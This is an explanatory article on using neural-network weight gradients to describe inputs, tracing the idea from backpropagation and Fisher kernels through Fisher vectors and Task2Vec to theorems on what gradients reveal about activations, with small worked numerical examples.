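# Weight gradients as explanations: describing an input by the change it asks of a neural network

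## What is a weight gradient, and why might it explain anything?

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. An ordinary image classifier has millions of them. A training program sets their values step by step. At each step, it feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and calculates how fast that error would grow if each weight were increased slightly. The resulting list, with one number per weight, is the weight gradient. The program uses it to adjust the weights and then discards it.

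A researcher can instead take a trained network, compute the weight gradient for a single input, leave the weights unchanged, and treat the gradient as a description of that input. The description may use the gradient's size, its direction, a compressed copy of it, or its similarity to other gradients, all of which can be called gradient signatures. The Fisher score, from statistics, is a version of this idea that predates deep learning. The gradient depends on what the network can already do with the input, so it should carry some information about how the network handles that input.

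### Loss and backpropagation

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) described the method that training programs still use to compute the gradient in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*. Their networks consist of units in layers. A unit multiplies each value it receives from below by the weight on that connection, adds up the products and applies a non-linear function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation. The calculation runs upwards from the input layer to the output and does not change the weights.

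A loss compares the network's output with a target, the output it should have given, and produces a single number that is larger for worse outputs. Rumelhart and colleagues used half the squared difference between output and target, summed over the output units. For classifiers, the usual choice today is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class.

Backpropagation finds the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight in one sweep from the top of the network to the bottom. If the loss is half the squared difference, the derivative at an output unit is output minus target. The chain rule then gives the derivative at each unit in the layer below. For every unit it feeds, that unit's derivative is multiplied by the weight on the connection, and the sum of these products is multiplied by the slope of the non-linear function. These derivatives, passed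 down from layer to layer, are the error signal. The derivative for any one weight is the error signal at the upper end of its connection times the activation at the lower end. The whole sweep takes only a small multiple of the computation needed for the forward calculation, as Grosse points out in *Taylor Approximations*, a chapter of course notes from the University of Toronto.

Ordinary training adds together the gradients of individual examples. When Rumelhart and colleagues taught a network to recognise symmetrical patterns, they summed the derivatives over all 64 possible patterns before each change to the weights, and repeated this 1,425 times. The sum gives the best direction to change the weights for the 64 patterns together, but it doesn't show what each pattern contributed, which a gradient signature requires.

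### A model with one weight

A model with a single weight is the simplest example that includes all of these quantities. If the model computes y = w × x with w = 2, then for the input x = 3 and the target 7, the output is 6 and the loss is ½ × (6 − 7)² = 0.5. The weight gradient is the error signal times the input, (6 − 7) × 3 = −3. It is negative because the loss falls when the weight rises.

How far it falls follows from a first-order Taylor approximation, which treats the loss as a straight line close to the current weights:

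new loss ≈ old loss + g · (change in the weights)

Here g is the gradient, and the dot means that each entry of g multiplies the change in its own weight before everything is added up. A training step of size s moves the weights against the gradient, so the change is −s × g, and the approximation becomes

fall in the loss ≈ s × ‖g‖²

where ‖g‖² is the squared length of the gradient, the sum of the squares of its entries.

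For the one-weight model and a step of 0.01, the formula predicts that the loss will fall by 0.01 × 9 = 0.09. The step takes the weight from 2 to 2.03 and the output from 6 to 6.09. The loss is now ½ × 0.91² = 0.414, a fall of 0.086. The fall is 0.004 smaller than predicted because the formula approximates the loss with a straight line, leaving out its curvature. Grosse gives a second-order version that adds a term for curvature. Here that term is ½ × 9 × 0.03², which accounts for the difference exactly because the loss is a parabola. The curvature term grows with the square of the step, so the simple formula is accurate only for small steps.

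By the formula, the longer an input's weight gradient is, the faster a small step of training on that input alone would lower its loss.

### Gradients of inputs, activations and weights

In the one-weight model, the derivative of the loss with respect to the output is −1. The derivative with respect to the input is −2, because the error signal of −1 is multiplied by the weight, 2. This input gradient measures how the loss would respond to a change in the input with the model fixed, while the weight gradient, −3, measures how it would respond to a change in the model with the input fixed. The two are easy to confuse because both are called gradients and both appear in work on explaining networks.

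Input gradients are better known than weight gradients. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) kept an image classifier's weights fixed and differentiated its score for one class with respect to every pixel of a picture. Large values mark the pixels where a small change would move the score most. Displayed as an image, these values form a saliency map. The maps contain information about where an object is. Simonyan and colleagues used them in a public object-localization contest, with a network trained only on class labels, and their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, whose system had fuller supervision.

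*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) gives a reason not to take such maps at face value. A classifier turns its raw class scores into probabilities with softmax, which depends only on the differences between scores. Adding the same amount to every score therefore changes neither the probabilities nor the loss. But that amount can depend on the image in any way, and this dependence changes the gradient of a raw score. Two classifiers with identical predictions can therefore have different saliency maps if the maps come from raw scores, as those of Simonyan and colleagues did. The gradient of a loss is unaffected, because the loss doesn't change, but the result is still a reason not to trust a gradient just because it looks orderly.

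Gradients with respect to activations fall between the two. If the quantity being differentiated is a loss, they are the error signal that backpropagation computes as it works back through the layers. Grad-CAM, a common visualisation technique, uses the gradients of a class score to weight a layer's activations and draw a heat map over the image.

Weight gradients had rarely been used outside training when researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology began using them to describe images. A closely related quantity, the output gradient, is the derivative of the network's output, rather than its loss, with respect to the weights. In the one-weight model, the output gradient is 3 for any target.

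### What the network does with an input, and what it would have to change

In *Backpropagated Gradient Representations for Anomaly Detection*, Kwon, Prabhushankar and colleagues (2020) argue for weight gradients by contrasting them with activations. Activations show how much of an input matches what the network has learned, while the weight gradient shows what the network would have to change to do better on that input.

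Their illustration uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then tries to rebuild the image from it. Suppose the autoencoder has learned only from handwritten zeros and is then given a five. It rebuilds the curves at the top and bottom, which resemble parts of a zero, but fails on the straight strokes in the middle. The difference between the five and the faulty copy is the reconstruction error, which measures how much of the image the autoencoder cannot reproduce. Backpropagating that error gives the weight changes that would begin to add the straight strokes. In a companion paper, *Novelty Detection Through Model-Based Characterization of Neural Networks*, Kwon, Prabhushankar and colleagues (2020) call the reconstruction error a view from the side of the data and the gradient a view from the side of the model.

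They see two advantages in using the gradient. First, reconstruction error is measured only at the output, whereas every layer has its own weight gradient, so unusual edges or colours in an image might show up in different layers from unusual content. Second, the gradient has a direction, and two inputs with equally large errors may require quite different changes to the weights. Both points are plausible, but the gradient in this example is computed from the reconstruction error, so any information it adds must come from the activations and weights also used to compute it.

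"Would have to change" also overstates what a derivative measures. In the one-weight model, removing the error takes an increase of one third, from 2 to 7/3. The gradient of −3 gives the right direction for that change but not its size. If we divide the input and the target by ten, to 0.3 and 0.7, the same increase still removes the error, but the gradient shrinks to −0.03, a hundredth of what it was. An input with larger numbers can therefore have a larger gradient for that reason alone. *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis* (Lee, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) describes gradients as the amount of change that a model requires, but "amount" is best read as the rate at which the loss drops as the weights start to move. In a network with millions of weights, many different changes would remove the same error, and the gradient identifies only the one that reduces the loss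 most steeply at the start.

### Someone has to choose the target

Without a target there is no loss, and so no weight gradient. With the one-weight model and the input 3, a target of 7 gives a gradient of −3, a target of 6 gives 0 and a target of 5 gives +3, although the input, weight and output are the same in all three cases. A weight gradient therefore describes an input relative to a target that a person chooses.

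The target is easy to choose for some networks. An autoencoder's target is its input, and a language model can use the next word of the text. Choosing a target is harder for a classifier in use, because nobody has labelled the image it has just received. Lee and colleagues use an artificial label that combines several classes. *Introspective Learning* (Prabhushankar and AlRegib, 2022) instead introduces each class in turn as the input's label and defines its quantity as the resulting change in the network's parameters. This gives one gradient per class, or a thousand for a network that sorts images into the thousand ImageNet categories. Each gradient corresponds to a question such as "why a spoonbill, rather than a flamingo?" Experiments are needed to determine which target works best.

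### Three meanings of "explanation"

Papers on weight gradients use the word "explanation", or words close to it, for claims of very different strength.

The most modest explanation a weight gradient might offer is that an input is unfamiliar, meaning unlike the training data. Such inputs are also called anomalies, novelties or out-of-distribution inputs. They may belong to a class the network was not trained on, or show a known class under new conditions, such as a traffic sign in heavy rain. A classifier assigns any image to one of its classes, often with high confidence, so a separate warning would be useful. Unfamiliarity depends on the network, as Lee and colleagues illustrate with a thought experiment. One network has learned the digits 0 and 6, another has learned 0, 6 and 7, and both receive a handwritten 1. Neither has a class for it, but the second can represent it tolerably well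 because it learned about straight lines from the 7s, while the first has learned only curves and crossings. Lee and colleagues therefore expect the first network to produce the larger gradient.

Researchers usually grade such warnings by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input has a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Suppose the score is gradient length, and two unfamiliar images have gradients of length 9 and 4, while two familiar ones have gradients of length 5 and 2. The unfamiliar image scores higher in three of the four possible pairs (all but 4 against 5), so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1, while a value well below 0.5 means that the score ranks inputs backwards. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so researchers can calculate it without choosing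 a threshold. For the same reason, a good AUROC does not determine how many false alarms a detector would raise in practice, where unfamiliar inputs may be rare.

A stronger claim is that the network treats certain inputs alike. If the gradients of two inputs point in nearly the same direction, a small training step that lowers the loss on one also lowers it on the other. This compares inputs by how training on them would change the network, so pictures that look different to a person could be neighbours. Researchers can test the claim by checking whether the groupings match a property they know independently, or whether training on one input changes the network's behaviour on its neighbours. AUROC on unfamiliar images is not evidence for this claim.

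The strongest claim is that a weight gradient identifies the mechanism, meaning which parts of the network produced the output and by what steps. The one-weight model gives reason to doubt this. With a target of 6, the weight gradient is zero, although the weight is what turns 3 into 6. The gradient measures how much the error would respond to a small change in the weight, so it can be zero even when the correct answer depends on that weight. To show that part of a network is responsible for an output, a researcher has to change that part and see whether the output changes. Prabhushankar and AlRegib call their gradient features *post-hoc* and say that these features don't give causal answers to the questions posed by the chosen labels.

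## How did Fisher scores and Fisher vectors use gradients to describe data?

Statisticians had a name for the gradient of a single data point long before anyone trained a deep network. They work with a probability model, a formula P(x | θ) that gives a probability to any data point x and has adjustable parameters θ. The Fisher score of x is the gradient of the logarithm of that probability with respect to the parameters:

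U = ∇ log P(x | θ)

The score has one entry for each parameter. An entry is positive if slightly increasing the parameter would make x more probable, and negative if it would make x less probable. When a network's loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, the weight gradient is the Fisher score with its sign reversed. Reversing the sign of every gradient changes neither their lengths nor their similarities to one another.

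In 1998, *Exploiting generative models in discriminative classifiers*, by Jaakkola and Haussler, used the score to solve a problem in classifying DNA and protein sequences. Biologists often described these sequences with hidden Markov models, which treat a sequence as the output of a chain of unobserved states and can handle sequences of any length. Methods that learn only the boundary between classes, such as support vector machines, had proved more accurate in other fields. But they need a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of any two examples, and nobody had a systematic way to define one for sequences of unequal length.

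The Fisher score removes the difficulty because its length depends only on the model. A protein of 100 amino acids and a protein of 400 both get one entry per parameter. Jaakkola and Haussler compared two scores with what they called the Fisher kernel:

K(x_i, x_j) = U_iᵀ F⁻¹ U_j

F is the Fisher information matrix, the average of U Uᵀ over data drawn from the model, where U Uᵀ is the table of all products of two entries of U. To classify a new example, a kernel method measures its similarity to every labelled training example. It multiplies each training example's label, +1 or −1, by that similarity and by a learned importance, then adds the results. The sign of the total is the predicted class.

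### Why the kernel includes the Fisher matrix

A plain dot product of two scores would also measure similarity, but it would depend on the units of the parameters. A Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 shows how F prevents this. If the mean is the only adjustable parameter, the score of a data point x is x minus the mean, divided by the variance, which here is x/4. The points 2, 4 and −2 have the scores 0.5, 1 and −0.5.

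With a single parameter, F is the average squared score, which here is one divided by the variance, or ¼. Dividing each score by the square root of F, which is ½, gives the normalised scores 1, 2 and −1, the signed distances from the mean in standard deviations. The kernel is the product of two normalised scores, so it is 2 for the pair (2, 4) and −1 for the pair (2, −2).

Suppose these numbers are in metres and we switch to centimetres. The points 2 and 4 become 200 and 400, the standard deviation becomes 200, and the scores shrink to 0.005 and 0.01. Their plain product falls from 0.5 to 0.00005, but F falls by the same factor of 10,000, so the kernel is still 2. Jaakkola and Haussler state more generally that the kernel stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of parameters. F corrects only for how we write the model down, so the point 4 still has a larger score than 2 because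 it lies further from the mean.

The kernel is a signed similarity rather than a distance. A positive value means that the same small change of the mean would make both points more probable, and a negative value means that a small change making one point more probable would make the other less probable. The kernel of 2 with itself is only 1, less than the kernel of 2 with 4, whereas a measure of closeness would rate no point closer to 2 than 2 itself. The squared distance between two points is the sum of each point's kernel with itself, minus twice the kernel of the pair. This gives 1 + 4 − 4 = 1 for the pair (2, 4) and 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 for the pair (2, −2).

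The similarity also depends on the model. If the mean were 3, the normalised scores of 2 and 4 would be −0.5 and 0.5, and their kernel value would be −0.25. The two points would count as opposites because raising the mean would make 4 more probable and 2 less probable.

Later work also relies on F as a measure of how sensitive a model's predictions are to its parameters. If the parameters change by a small amount δ, then ½ δᵀ F δ approximates how far the model's probability distribution moves, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A large diagonal entry in F therefore means that the predictions are sensitive to the corresponding parameter.

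For a large model, F is impractical to compute in full, because with a million parameters it has a trillion entries. Jaakkola and Haussler considered the matrix less important than the scores, argued that it becomes immaterial as data accumulate, and left it out of one of their experiments. Most later methods keep only the diagonal or drop F altogether. The diagonal corrects for the scale of each parameter separately, but not for changes that mix parameters.

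### Gradients of a model that has learned nothing

Jaakkola and Haussler first tested the kernel on splice sites, the boundaries in a gene between the parts a cell uses to make a protein and the parts it cuts out. They had 9,350 roundworm DNA fragments, each 25 letters long, of which 2,029 came from true splice sites. To see how much the quality of the probability model matters, they chose the worst one they could. It gives each of the four DNA letters a probability of ¼ at every position, so all fragments are equally probable.

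A classifier built on this model's Fisher scores still made fewer errors than two better probability models used on their own. One treated the positions as independent but learned the letter frequencies, and the other combined three such models for each class.

The reason is that a fragment's score specifies every letter in it. If the probability of each letter at each position is treated as a parameter, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to the probability of G at position 7, for example, is 4 if the fragment has a G there and 0 otherwise. The score thus has 100 entries, and the 25 that equal 4 identify the letter at each position. Jaakkola and Haussler also added 1 to the kernel and squared the result, which let the classifier use combinations of letters at two positions. All of the system's information about splice sites came from the labels given to that classifier.

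Under the uniform model, all the fragments have the same loss and their gradients all have length 20, so the gradients differ only in direction. A gradient can therefore carry a great deal of information that the loss lacks. But all of that information may be about the input rather than what the model has learned, so good classification from gradients is weak evidence that they explain a model.

The second experiment used hidden Markov models trained on real proteins to recognise distant relatives within the glycosyltransferases, a group of enzymes whose sequences differ greatly. Jaakkola and Haussler left out one of the group's four families, trained on the other three, and checked whether the system recognised the missing family. With only about 100 training examples and several thousand parameters, a classifier on the scores, used without F, clearly outperformed the hidden Markov model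 that produced them. *Using the Fisher kernel method to detect remote protein homologies* (Jaakkola, Diekhans and Haussler, 1999) then applied the method to a standard classification of proteins by structure.

If the model includes the class label as a hidden variable, a classifier using the Fisher kernel is also guaranteed to be at least as accurate, in the limit of unlimited data, as picking the most probable class under the model. This guarantee does not cover small datasets.

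### The scores of the training data cancel out

A maximum-likelihood fit uses the parameters that make the training data as probable as possible. The slope at a smooth maximum is zero, so the gradient of the total log-probability is zero at these parameters. That gradient is the sum of the scores of the individual data points, so the average score over the training data is also zero.

For the points 2, 4 and −2, the best-fitting mean is 4/3. The points differ from it by 2/3, 8/3 and −10/3. These differences are the scores, and they add up to zero, although none of them is zero. Each score measures how its point departs from what is typical of the data, because subtracting the mean has removed the typical part.

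A new dataset that resembles the training data should also have an average score near zero, while a different dataset generally will not. In neural networks, the training scores average only approximately to zero, because training usually stops before the exact optimum and often includes a penalty on large weights. A single score is harder to interpret than an average, since even ordinary training points have nonzero scores. Kwon and colleagues later drew on the Fisher kernel to justify using an autoencoder's gradients to detect unfamiliar images.

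### Fisher vectors for images

Computer vision also had to handle inputs of unequal length. A common first step was to describe many small patches of an image, each by a list of numbers called a descriptor, and the number of patches could vary between images. The standard solution, the bag of visual words, sorted the descriptors into clusters called "words" and counted how many fell into each. Perronnin and Dance (2007), in *Fisher Kernels on Visual Vocabularies for Image Categorization*, replaced the counts with gradients.

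Their vocabulary is a Gaussian mixture, a probability model that adds together K Gaussian distributions, each with its own weight w, mean μ and standard deviation σ in every one of the D dimensions of a descriptor. A descriptor x usually lies within reach of several components. Its soft assignment to component k is the share of its probability that comes from that component:

γ_k = w_k N_k(x) / [w_1 N_1(x) + … + w_K N_K(x)]

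where N_k(x) is the density of component k at x. The derivative of the logarithm of a sum brings out exactly this share. The score for any parameter of component k is therefore γ_k times the score that a single Gaussian would give. Writing z for the distance (x − μ)/σ in one dimension, the scores are

for the mean: γ_k × z / σ

for the standard deviation: γ_k × (z² − 1) / σ

The next step is to average these over the T descriptors of the image and divide by the square root of the Fisher information. If nearly every descriptor belongs to one component, F is close to diagonal, with entries w_k/σ² for the mean and 2w_k/σ² for the standard deviation. The σ cancels, which leaves

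mean entry = (1 / T√w_k) × sum of γ_k z

spread entry = (1 / T√(2w_k)) × sum of γ_k (z² − 1)

The list of all these entries is the Fisher vector. It has two entries for each dimension of each component, so its length is 2KD. With 256 components and 64-dimensional descriptors, it has 32,768 entries, while a bag-of-words vector with a 256-word vocabulary has 256.

The earlier Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 can serve as a mixture with one component, and the points 2, 4 and −2 as an image with three one-number descriptors. Their z values are 1, 2 and −1. The mean entry is 2/3, or 0.67, and the spread entry is (0 + 3 + 0)/3 divided by √2, or 0.71. Both are positive because the descriptors lie above the component's mean on average and are more spread out around it than the component's standard deviation implies. A bag of words would record only the number of descriptors, 3. Such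 counts correspond to the gradient for the mixture weights, so Perronnin and Dance could present the Fisher kernel as an extension of the bag of words. They tested it on 19 categories of their own and on a public benchmark, VOC 2006, and found that a vocabulary learned from one set of categories worked almost as well on another.

In 2010, Perronnin, Sánchez and Mensink admitted in *Improving the Fisher Kernel for Large-Scale Image Classification* that the richer representation had not yet proved superior to plain counting in practice. They made several changes, including two normalisations that became standard. Power normalisation replaces each entry by the square root of its size and keeps the sign, which shrinks the few very large entries relative to the rest. Length normalisation then divides the vector by its length. For example, power normalisation turns (0.67, 0.71) into (0.82, 0.84),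 and length normalisation turns that into (0.70, 0.72).

Length normalisation makes sense because of the cancellation described above. Patches of ordinary background resemble the data the mixture was fitted to, so their scores largely cancel, and an image with a lot of background gets a short vector. Dividing by the length removes this effect and leaves only the direction, which was what mattered for recognising objects. It also removes any information the length held about how unusual the image was.

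On VOC 2007, a benchmark with 20 kinds of object, the changes raised average precision from 47.9% to 58.3%. Average precision measures how well a system ranks images that contain an object above those that don't, and 100% is a perfect ranking. The method could also handle large collections. Sánchez, Perronnin and Mensink (2010), in *Improved Fisher Vector for Large Scale Image Classification*, pointed out that a kernel classifier with the Fisher kernel is the same as a linear classifier on the normalised scores, which takes much less computation to train. They used this approach for their entry in the 2010 ImageNet contest. According to Gordo, Gaidon and Perronnin (2015), in *Deep Fishing*, the leading teams of 2010 and 2011 relied on encodings of this kind, until a convolutional network beat them in 2012.

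### From probability models to neural networks

A classifier trained on the negative log-probability of the correct class is a probability model, so backpropagation computes its Fisher scores with the opposite sign. But it models the probability of a label given an image, not the probability of the image, so computing a score for an unlabelled image requires a target.

Gordo and colleagues gave every class an equal share of the label, which is one thousandth each for 1,000 classes. They took networks trained on ImageNet, computed the gradient for one layer's weights, and gave it to a separate classifier that learned the VOC categories. With AlexNet, the best layer of activations reached a mean average precision of 79.4% on VOC 2007, and the best layer of gradients reached 80.9%. Joining the activations of two neighbouring layers reached at most 79.7%, so using two layers at once does not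 fully explain the gain. With VGG16, a deeper and more accurate network, the gain was much smaller, from 89.4% to 90.0%. Gradients from the final layer gave little or no benefit in either network.

These gradients contain between 4 million and 36 million numbers per layer, but Gordo and colleagues didn't have to write them out to compare them. Each weight's derivative is an activation times an error signal, so the dot product of two gradients equals the dot product of their activations times the dot product of their error signals.

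Mu, Liang and Li (2020), in *Gradients as Features for Deep Representation Learning*, took a related approach that needs no label for the new image. Their abstract refers to gradients of a loss, but the method uses output gradients, taken from the class scores. They start with a network trained for one purpose and fit an ordinary linear classifier to its activations for a new task. Then they fit a second model that adds the output gradients:

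prediction = w₁ · activations + w₂ · output gradients

This is a first-order Taylor approximation of fine-tuning, the usual practice of continuing to train the network on the new task. The numbers in w₂ stand in for the weight changes that fine-tuning would make, but the network itself doesn't change. The better the approximation, the closer the model should come to a fine-tuned network. Mu and colleagues also found a way to compute the second term in a single forward pass, without storing any gradients.

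The table gives some of their results. The first two networks learned without labels to generate images, the third learned to solve jigsaw puzzles cut from photographs, and the last learned to recognize the ImageNet classes. The gradients come only from the top layer or block. The scores are percentages, measuring accuracy for CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and SVHN (house numbers), and mean average precision for VOC 2007 and COCO 2014 (photographs of everyday objects).

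| Network and new task | Activations | Gradients | Both | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiGAN encoder, CIFAR-10 | 62.87 | 70.14 | 70.51 | 71.78 |
| VAE encoder, SVHN | 81.95 | 91.44 | 90.90 | 93.61 |
| Jigsaw network, VOC 2007 | 57.83 | 57.73 | 61.70 | 67.88 |
| ImageNet network, VOC 2007 | 83.59 | 84.63 | 84.95 | 84.14 |
| ImageNet network, COCO 2014 | 62.98 | 66.33 | 66.45 | 63.43 |

Gradients helped most where the activations were weak. For the jigsaw network, gradients alone worked no better than activations alone, but combining them worked better than either. Fine-tuning that network worked far better still, probably because solving jigsaws has little to do with naming objects, so the weights would have to change too much for a linear approximation to be accurate.

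The uniform DNA model suggests that such gradients may be only a rich copy of the input. Mu and colleagues ran a relevant control on CIFAR-10. Gradients from a network with entirely random weights reached 23.09% accuracy on their own, against 70.14% for the trained network, and adding them to the activations brought no improvement. So the useful information depended on what the network had learned, and the extra adjustable numbers in w₂ couldn't account for the gain. When only the final linear layer was random, the gradients still reached 70.28%, so their usefulness came from the learned features below that layer rather than the particular classes at the top. The control is better evidence than accuracy alone that gradients reflect the network, but it doesn't show what any single gradient means.

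### Fisher information as a description of a task

In *Task2Vec*, Achille, Maji and colleagues (2019) describe whole tasks rather than single inputs, where a task is a set of labeled images. They use the same probe network for every task, a ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet. For each task, they retrain only the probe's final layer, then estimate the Fisher information matrix for the weights in the earlier layers. They keep only the matrix's diagonal and average it over the weights of each filter, a small pattern detector that the network slides across the image. The resulting vector has one number per filter, so its length doesn't depend on the number of classes or images.

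Each number measures how sensitive the network's predictions on this task are to changes in that filter. Calculating these numbers directly was too noisy on small datasets, so Achille and colleagues estimated them by adding random noise to the weights and finding how much noise each filter could take before the predictions got worse. Because the diagonal of F contains averages of squared gradients, the vector can show that a filter matters for a task, but not whether its weights should go up or down.

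The collection contained 1,460 tasks. For tasks that distinguished species, the distances between vectors roughly followed the biological family tree. Clothing tasks were a sharper test because they all used the same kind of images and differed only in their labels. Average activations put these tasks into one shapeless cluster, since activations do not depend on the labels. The Fisher vectors separated the tasks and placed "jeans" near "denim" and "ripped".

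The vectors were also meant to help choose a good starting network for a new task from a library of specialised networks. In a test with 50 species tasks, the best possible choices gave an average error of 31.24%. Always using the general ImageNet network gave a relative increase of 30% over that error, and picking the specialist with the most similar task vector gave an increase of 43%. The increase fell to 10% when Achille and colleagues adjusted the measure to favour specialists trained on more complex tasks. On a more varied set of tasks, plain similarity beat the general network, with an error 40% above the best possible, compared with 76% for the general network. A specialist trained on a similar task is not always a good starting point, because it may have learned too little if that task was small and easy.

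### The true and the empirical Fisher matrix

The Fisher information matrix of a classifier requires an average over labels. The true Fisher matrix uses labels drawn from the network's predicted probabilities, while the empirical Fisher matrix uses the labels in the dataset. Many papers compute the empirical matrix but call it "the Fisher". Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) criticise this habit in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*.

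The one-weight model from the first section, y = w × x with w = 2 and x = 3, shows how much the two matrices can differ. It becomes a probability model if we treat its output, 6, as the mean of a Gaussian with standard deviation 1. The score is then (target − output) × 3. The empirical matrix is the squared score at the actual target, which is 9 for a target of 7, 36 for a target of 8 and 0 for a target of 6. The true matrix is the average squared score over targets drawn from the Gaussian. Their average squared distance from the output is 1, so the true matrix is 1 × 3² = 9 whatever the actual target is.

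With a target of 6, the weight gradient and the empirical matrix are both zero, but the true matrix is not, because the output still depends on the weight. In a large network that fits its training data almost perfectly, the scores of nearly all training examples shrink towards zero, and so does the empirical matrix. This is a stronger condition than a maximum-likelihood fit, where the scores add up to zero but their squares do not.

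Kunstner and colleagues accept that the empirical matrix approaches the true one when the model fits well, as its defenders argue, but only under two conditions: the model must be able to represent the real distribution of labels, and there must be enough data, relative to the size of the model, to find it. Deep networks rarely meet both. High accuracy doesn't guarantee a match either. In one of their examples, the empirical matrix was far from the true one for models that classified at least 85% of cases correctly, but close to it for a model that classified only 73% correctly but made the right assumptions about the data.

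Kunstner and colleagues were mainly concerned with training methods that use F to choose the direction of each step. On one small regression problem, the empirical matrix led to steps almost opposite to the correct ones. Confusing the empirical matrix with the true one also affects anyone who uses F to judge which weights matter, including those who factorise such matrices to look for separate mechanisms in a network. Kunstner and colleagues argue that saving computation does not justify using the empirical matrix, because drawing one label from the network's predictions for each input gives an unbiased estimate of the true matrix with the same amount of computation.

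The empirical matrix still measures how much the gradients of individual examples vary, which may explain why training methods based on it often work. Practical results with task vectors also suggest that it is useful. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) replaces the Fisher information in Task2Vec with the running average of squared gradients that many training programs keep anyway. It tests both versions by ranking datasets by how much training on them first would help with a later task. The squared gradients placed the best dataset higher, on average, than the Fisher information did, and both did better than choosing the largest dataset.

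## What does a weight gradient record about an input?

The derivative for any weight is an activation multiplied by an error signal, so a weight gradient contains information about the activations, although Kwon and colleagues presented the two as different views of an input. The number of these products that the network adds together largely determines how much information about the activations and the original input remains in the gradient.

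### One layer and one input

Suppose a linear layer with two inputs and two outputs receives the values (1, 2), and the error signal at its outputs is (3, −1). Each of the four weights connects one input to one output, and its derivative is the product of the numbers at its two ends. With a row for each input and a column for each output, the gradient is a matrix with the rows

(3, −1)

(6, −2)

This matrix is the outer product of the layer's input and its error signal. *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) uses the same formula for the layers of language models. The second row is twice the first because the second input value is twice the first, so the matrix has only one independent row, which means its rank is 1. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, but 2,000 numbers determine its gradient for a single input.

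Most layers also add an adjustable number, called a bias, to each output. The derivative of the loss with respect to a bias is the error signal at that output, so the bias gradient here is (3, −1). Anyone who has both gradients can recover the input by division. Dividing the first column of the matrix, (3, 6), by 3 gives (1, 2), and so does dividing the second column, (−1, −2), by −1. Without the bias gradient, the matrix determines the input only up to its scale, since an input of (2, 4) with an error signal of (1.5, −0.5) produces the same matrix.

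Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues prove a general version of this in *Inverting Gradients* (2020). If a network starts with fully connected layers, where every input feeds every output, and at least one of them has a bias, the gradient determines the network's input exactly, whatever layers come afterwards. The error signal at each of these initial layers must also have at least one nonzero entry.

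Many image classifiers end with a fully connected layer. The gradient of that layer contains the activations just below it, and its bias gradient is the error signal at the output. When the loss is the negative log-probability of the target, the error signal is the predicted probability for every wrong class, and the predicted probability minus 1 for the target. If a classifier predicts 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for three classes and the target is the second class, the error signal is (0.7, −0.8, 0.1). The negative entry marks the target, and adding 1 to it restores the predicted probability. So the last layer's gradient adds only the prediction and the target to the activations, which may be why Gordo and colleagues, who gave every image the same target, found little or no benefit in gradients from the final layer.

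The length of an outer product is the length of the input times the length of the error signal. In the example, these are √5 and √10, so the gradient has length √50, or about 7.1. A long gradient can therefore come from a large error or large activations. Geiping and colleagues write that the length captures only how well the model already fits the data point, while the direction can carry significant information. Their claim about length is too strong, because the length also depends on the activations.

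### Equal gradients imply equal activations

Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021), in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, extend the argument to all the layers of a network at once. They work with output gradients and start with networks that have a single output and no shared weights, so each weight belongs to one connection. The derivative of the output with respect to a weight is again a product, here of the activation at the lower end of the connection and the impact of the unit at the upper end. A unit's impact is the rate at which the output changes with that unit's sum. The derivative for the unit's bias is the impact alone.

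If two inputs give the same output gradient, dividing each weight's derivative by the matching bias derivative gives the same activation for both. This division is impossible where the bias derivative is zero, so the theorem proves only that the two inputs share all of what Charpiat and colleagues call useful activities, the activations for which a small change would alter the output.

A value can fail to be useful because the network multiplies it by a weight of zero, or because its effects along different paths cancel out. Another common reason is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If a unit's sum is −2 for one input and −5 for another, the ReLU outputs 0 for both, and the gradient does not distinguish them. A description of what the network does with an input can reasonably omit the difference between −2 and −5, because it had no effect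 on the output.

A companion theorem states that two inputs with equal output gradients have equal outputs. When the last layer is linear, the derivatives for its weights are the activations it receives, which together with the weights determine the output. If the output passes through a ReLU and comes out as zero, the whole gradient is zero, and two inputs with nothing else in common can share it. The theorem still holds, since both outputs are 0, but the gradient contains no information about the activations.

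When the network has a single output, the weight gradient is the output gradient multiplied by one number, the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. The same division therefore recovers the useful activations from a weight gradient, as long as that number isn't zero.

Two real inputs rarely have exactly equal gradients. Charpiat and colleagues also show that nearly equal gradient directions imply nearly equal outputs, up to a constant that depends on the network, and they use output gradients to measure how similar two inputs are. Nearly equal gradients guarantee less about individual activations than exactly equal ones do, because an activation with a tiny impact contributes little to the gradient and so could differ a lot between the two inputs.

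In networks without shared weights, a full gradient contains the activations that matter, together with the error signal or impact that multiplies each of them. It isn't surprising, then, that Mu and colleagues found that a classifier can sometimes do better with gradients than with activations. We can't assume the same of a short signature made from the gradient. The gradient's length, for example, is a single number, and most of what the theorems guarantee no longer holds when only that number is kept.

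### What shared weights hide

Most modern networks share weights. A convolutional layer applies each filter weight at every position in the image, so the weight's derivative is the sum of the products from all positions.

The smallest example is a filter with one weight applied to two pixels. If the impact is 1 at both positions, the pixels (1, 5) give a derivative of 1 + 5 = 6, and so do the pixels (5, 1). The gradient records the total brightness but not its position. If the impact is 2 at the left pixel and 1 at the right, the two images give 7 and 11, so the gradient contains some information about position, but it is still one number for two pixels. Charpiat and colleagues conclude that similar gradients in a convolutional network no longer imply similar activations in the first layer, only similar averages over the image, weighted by impact.

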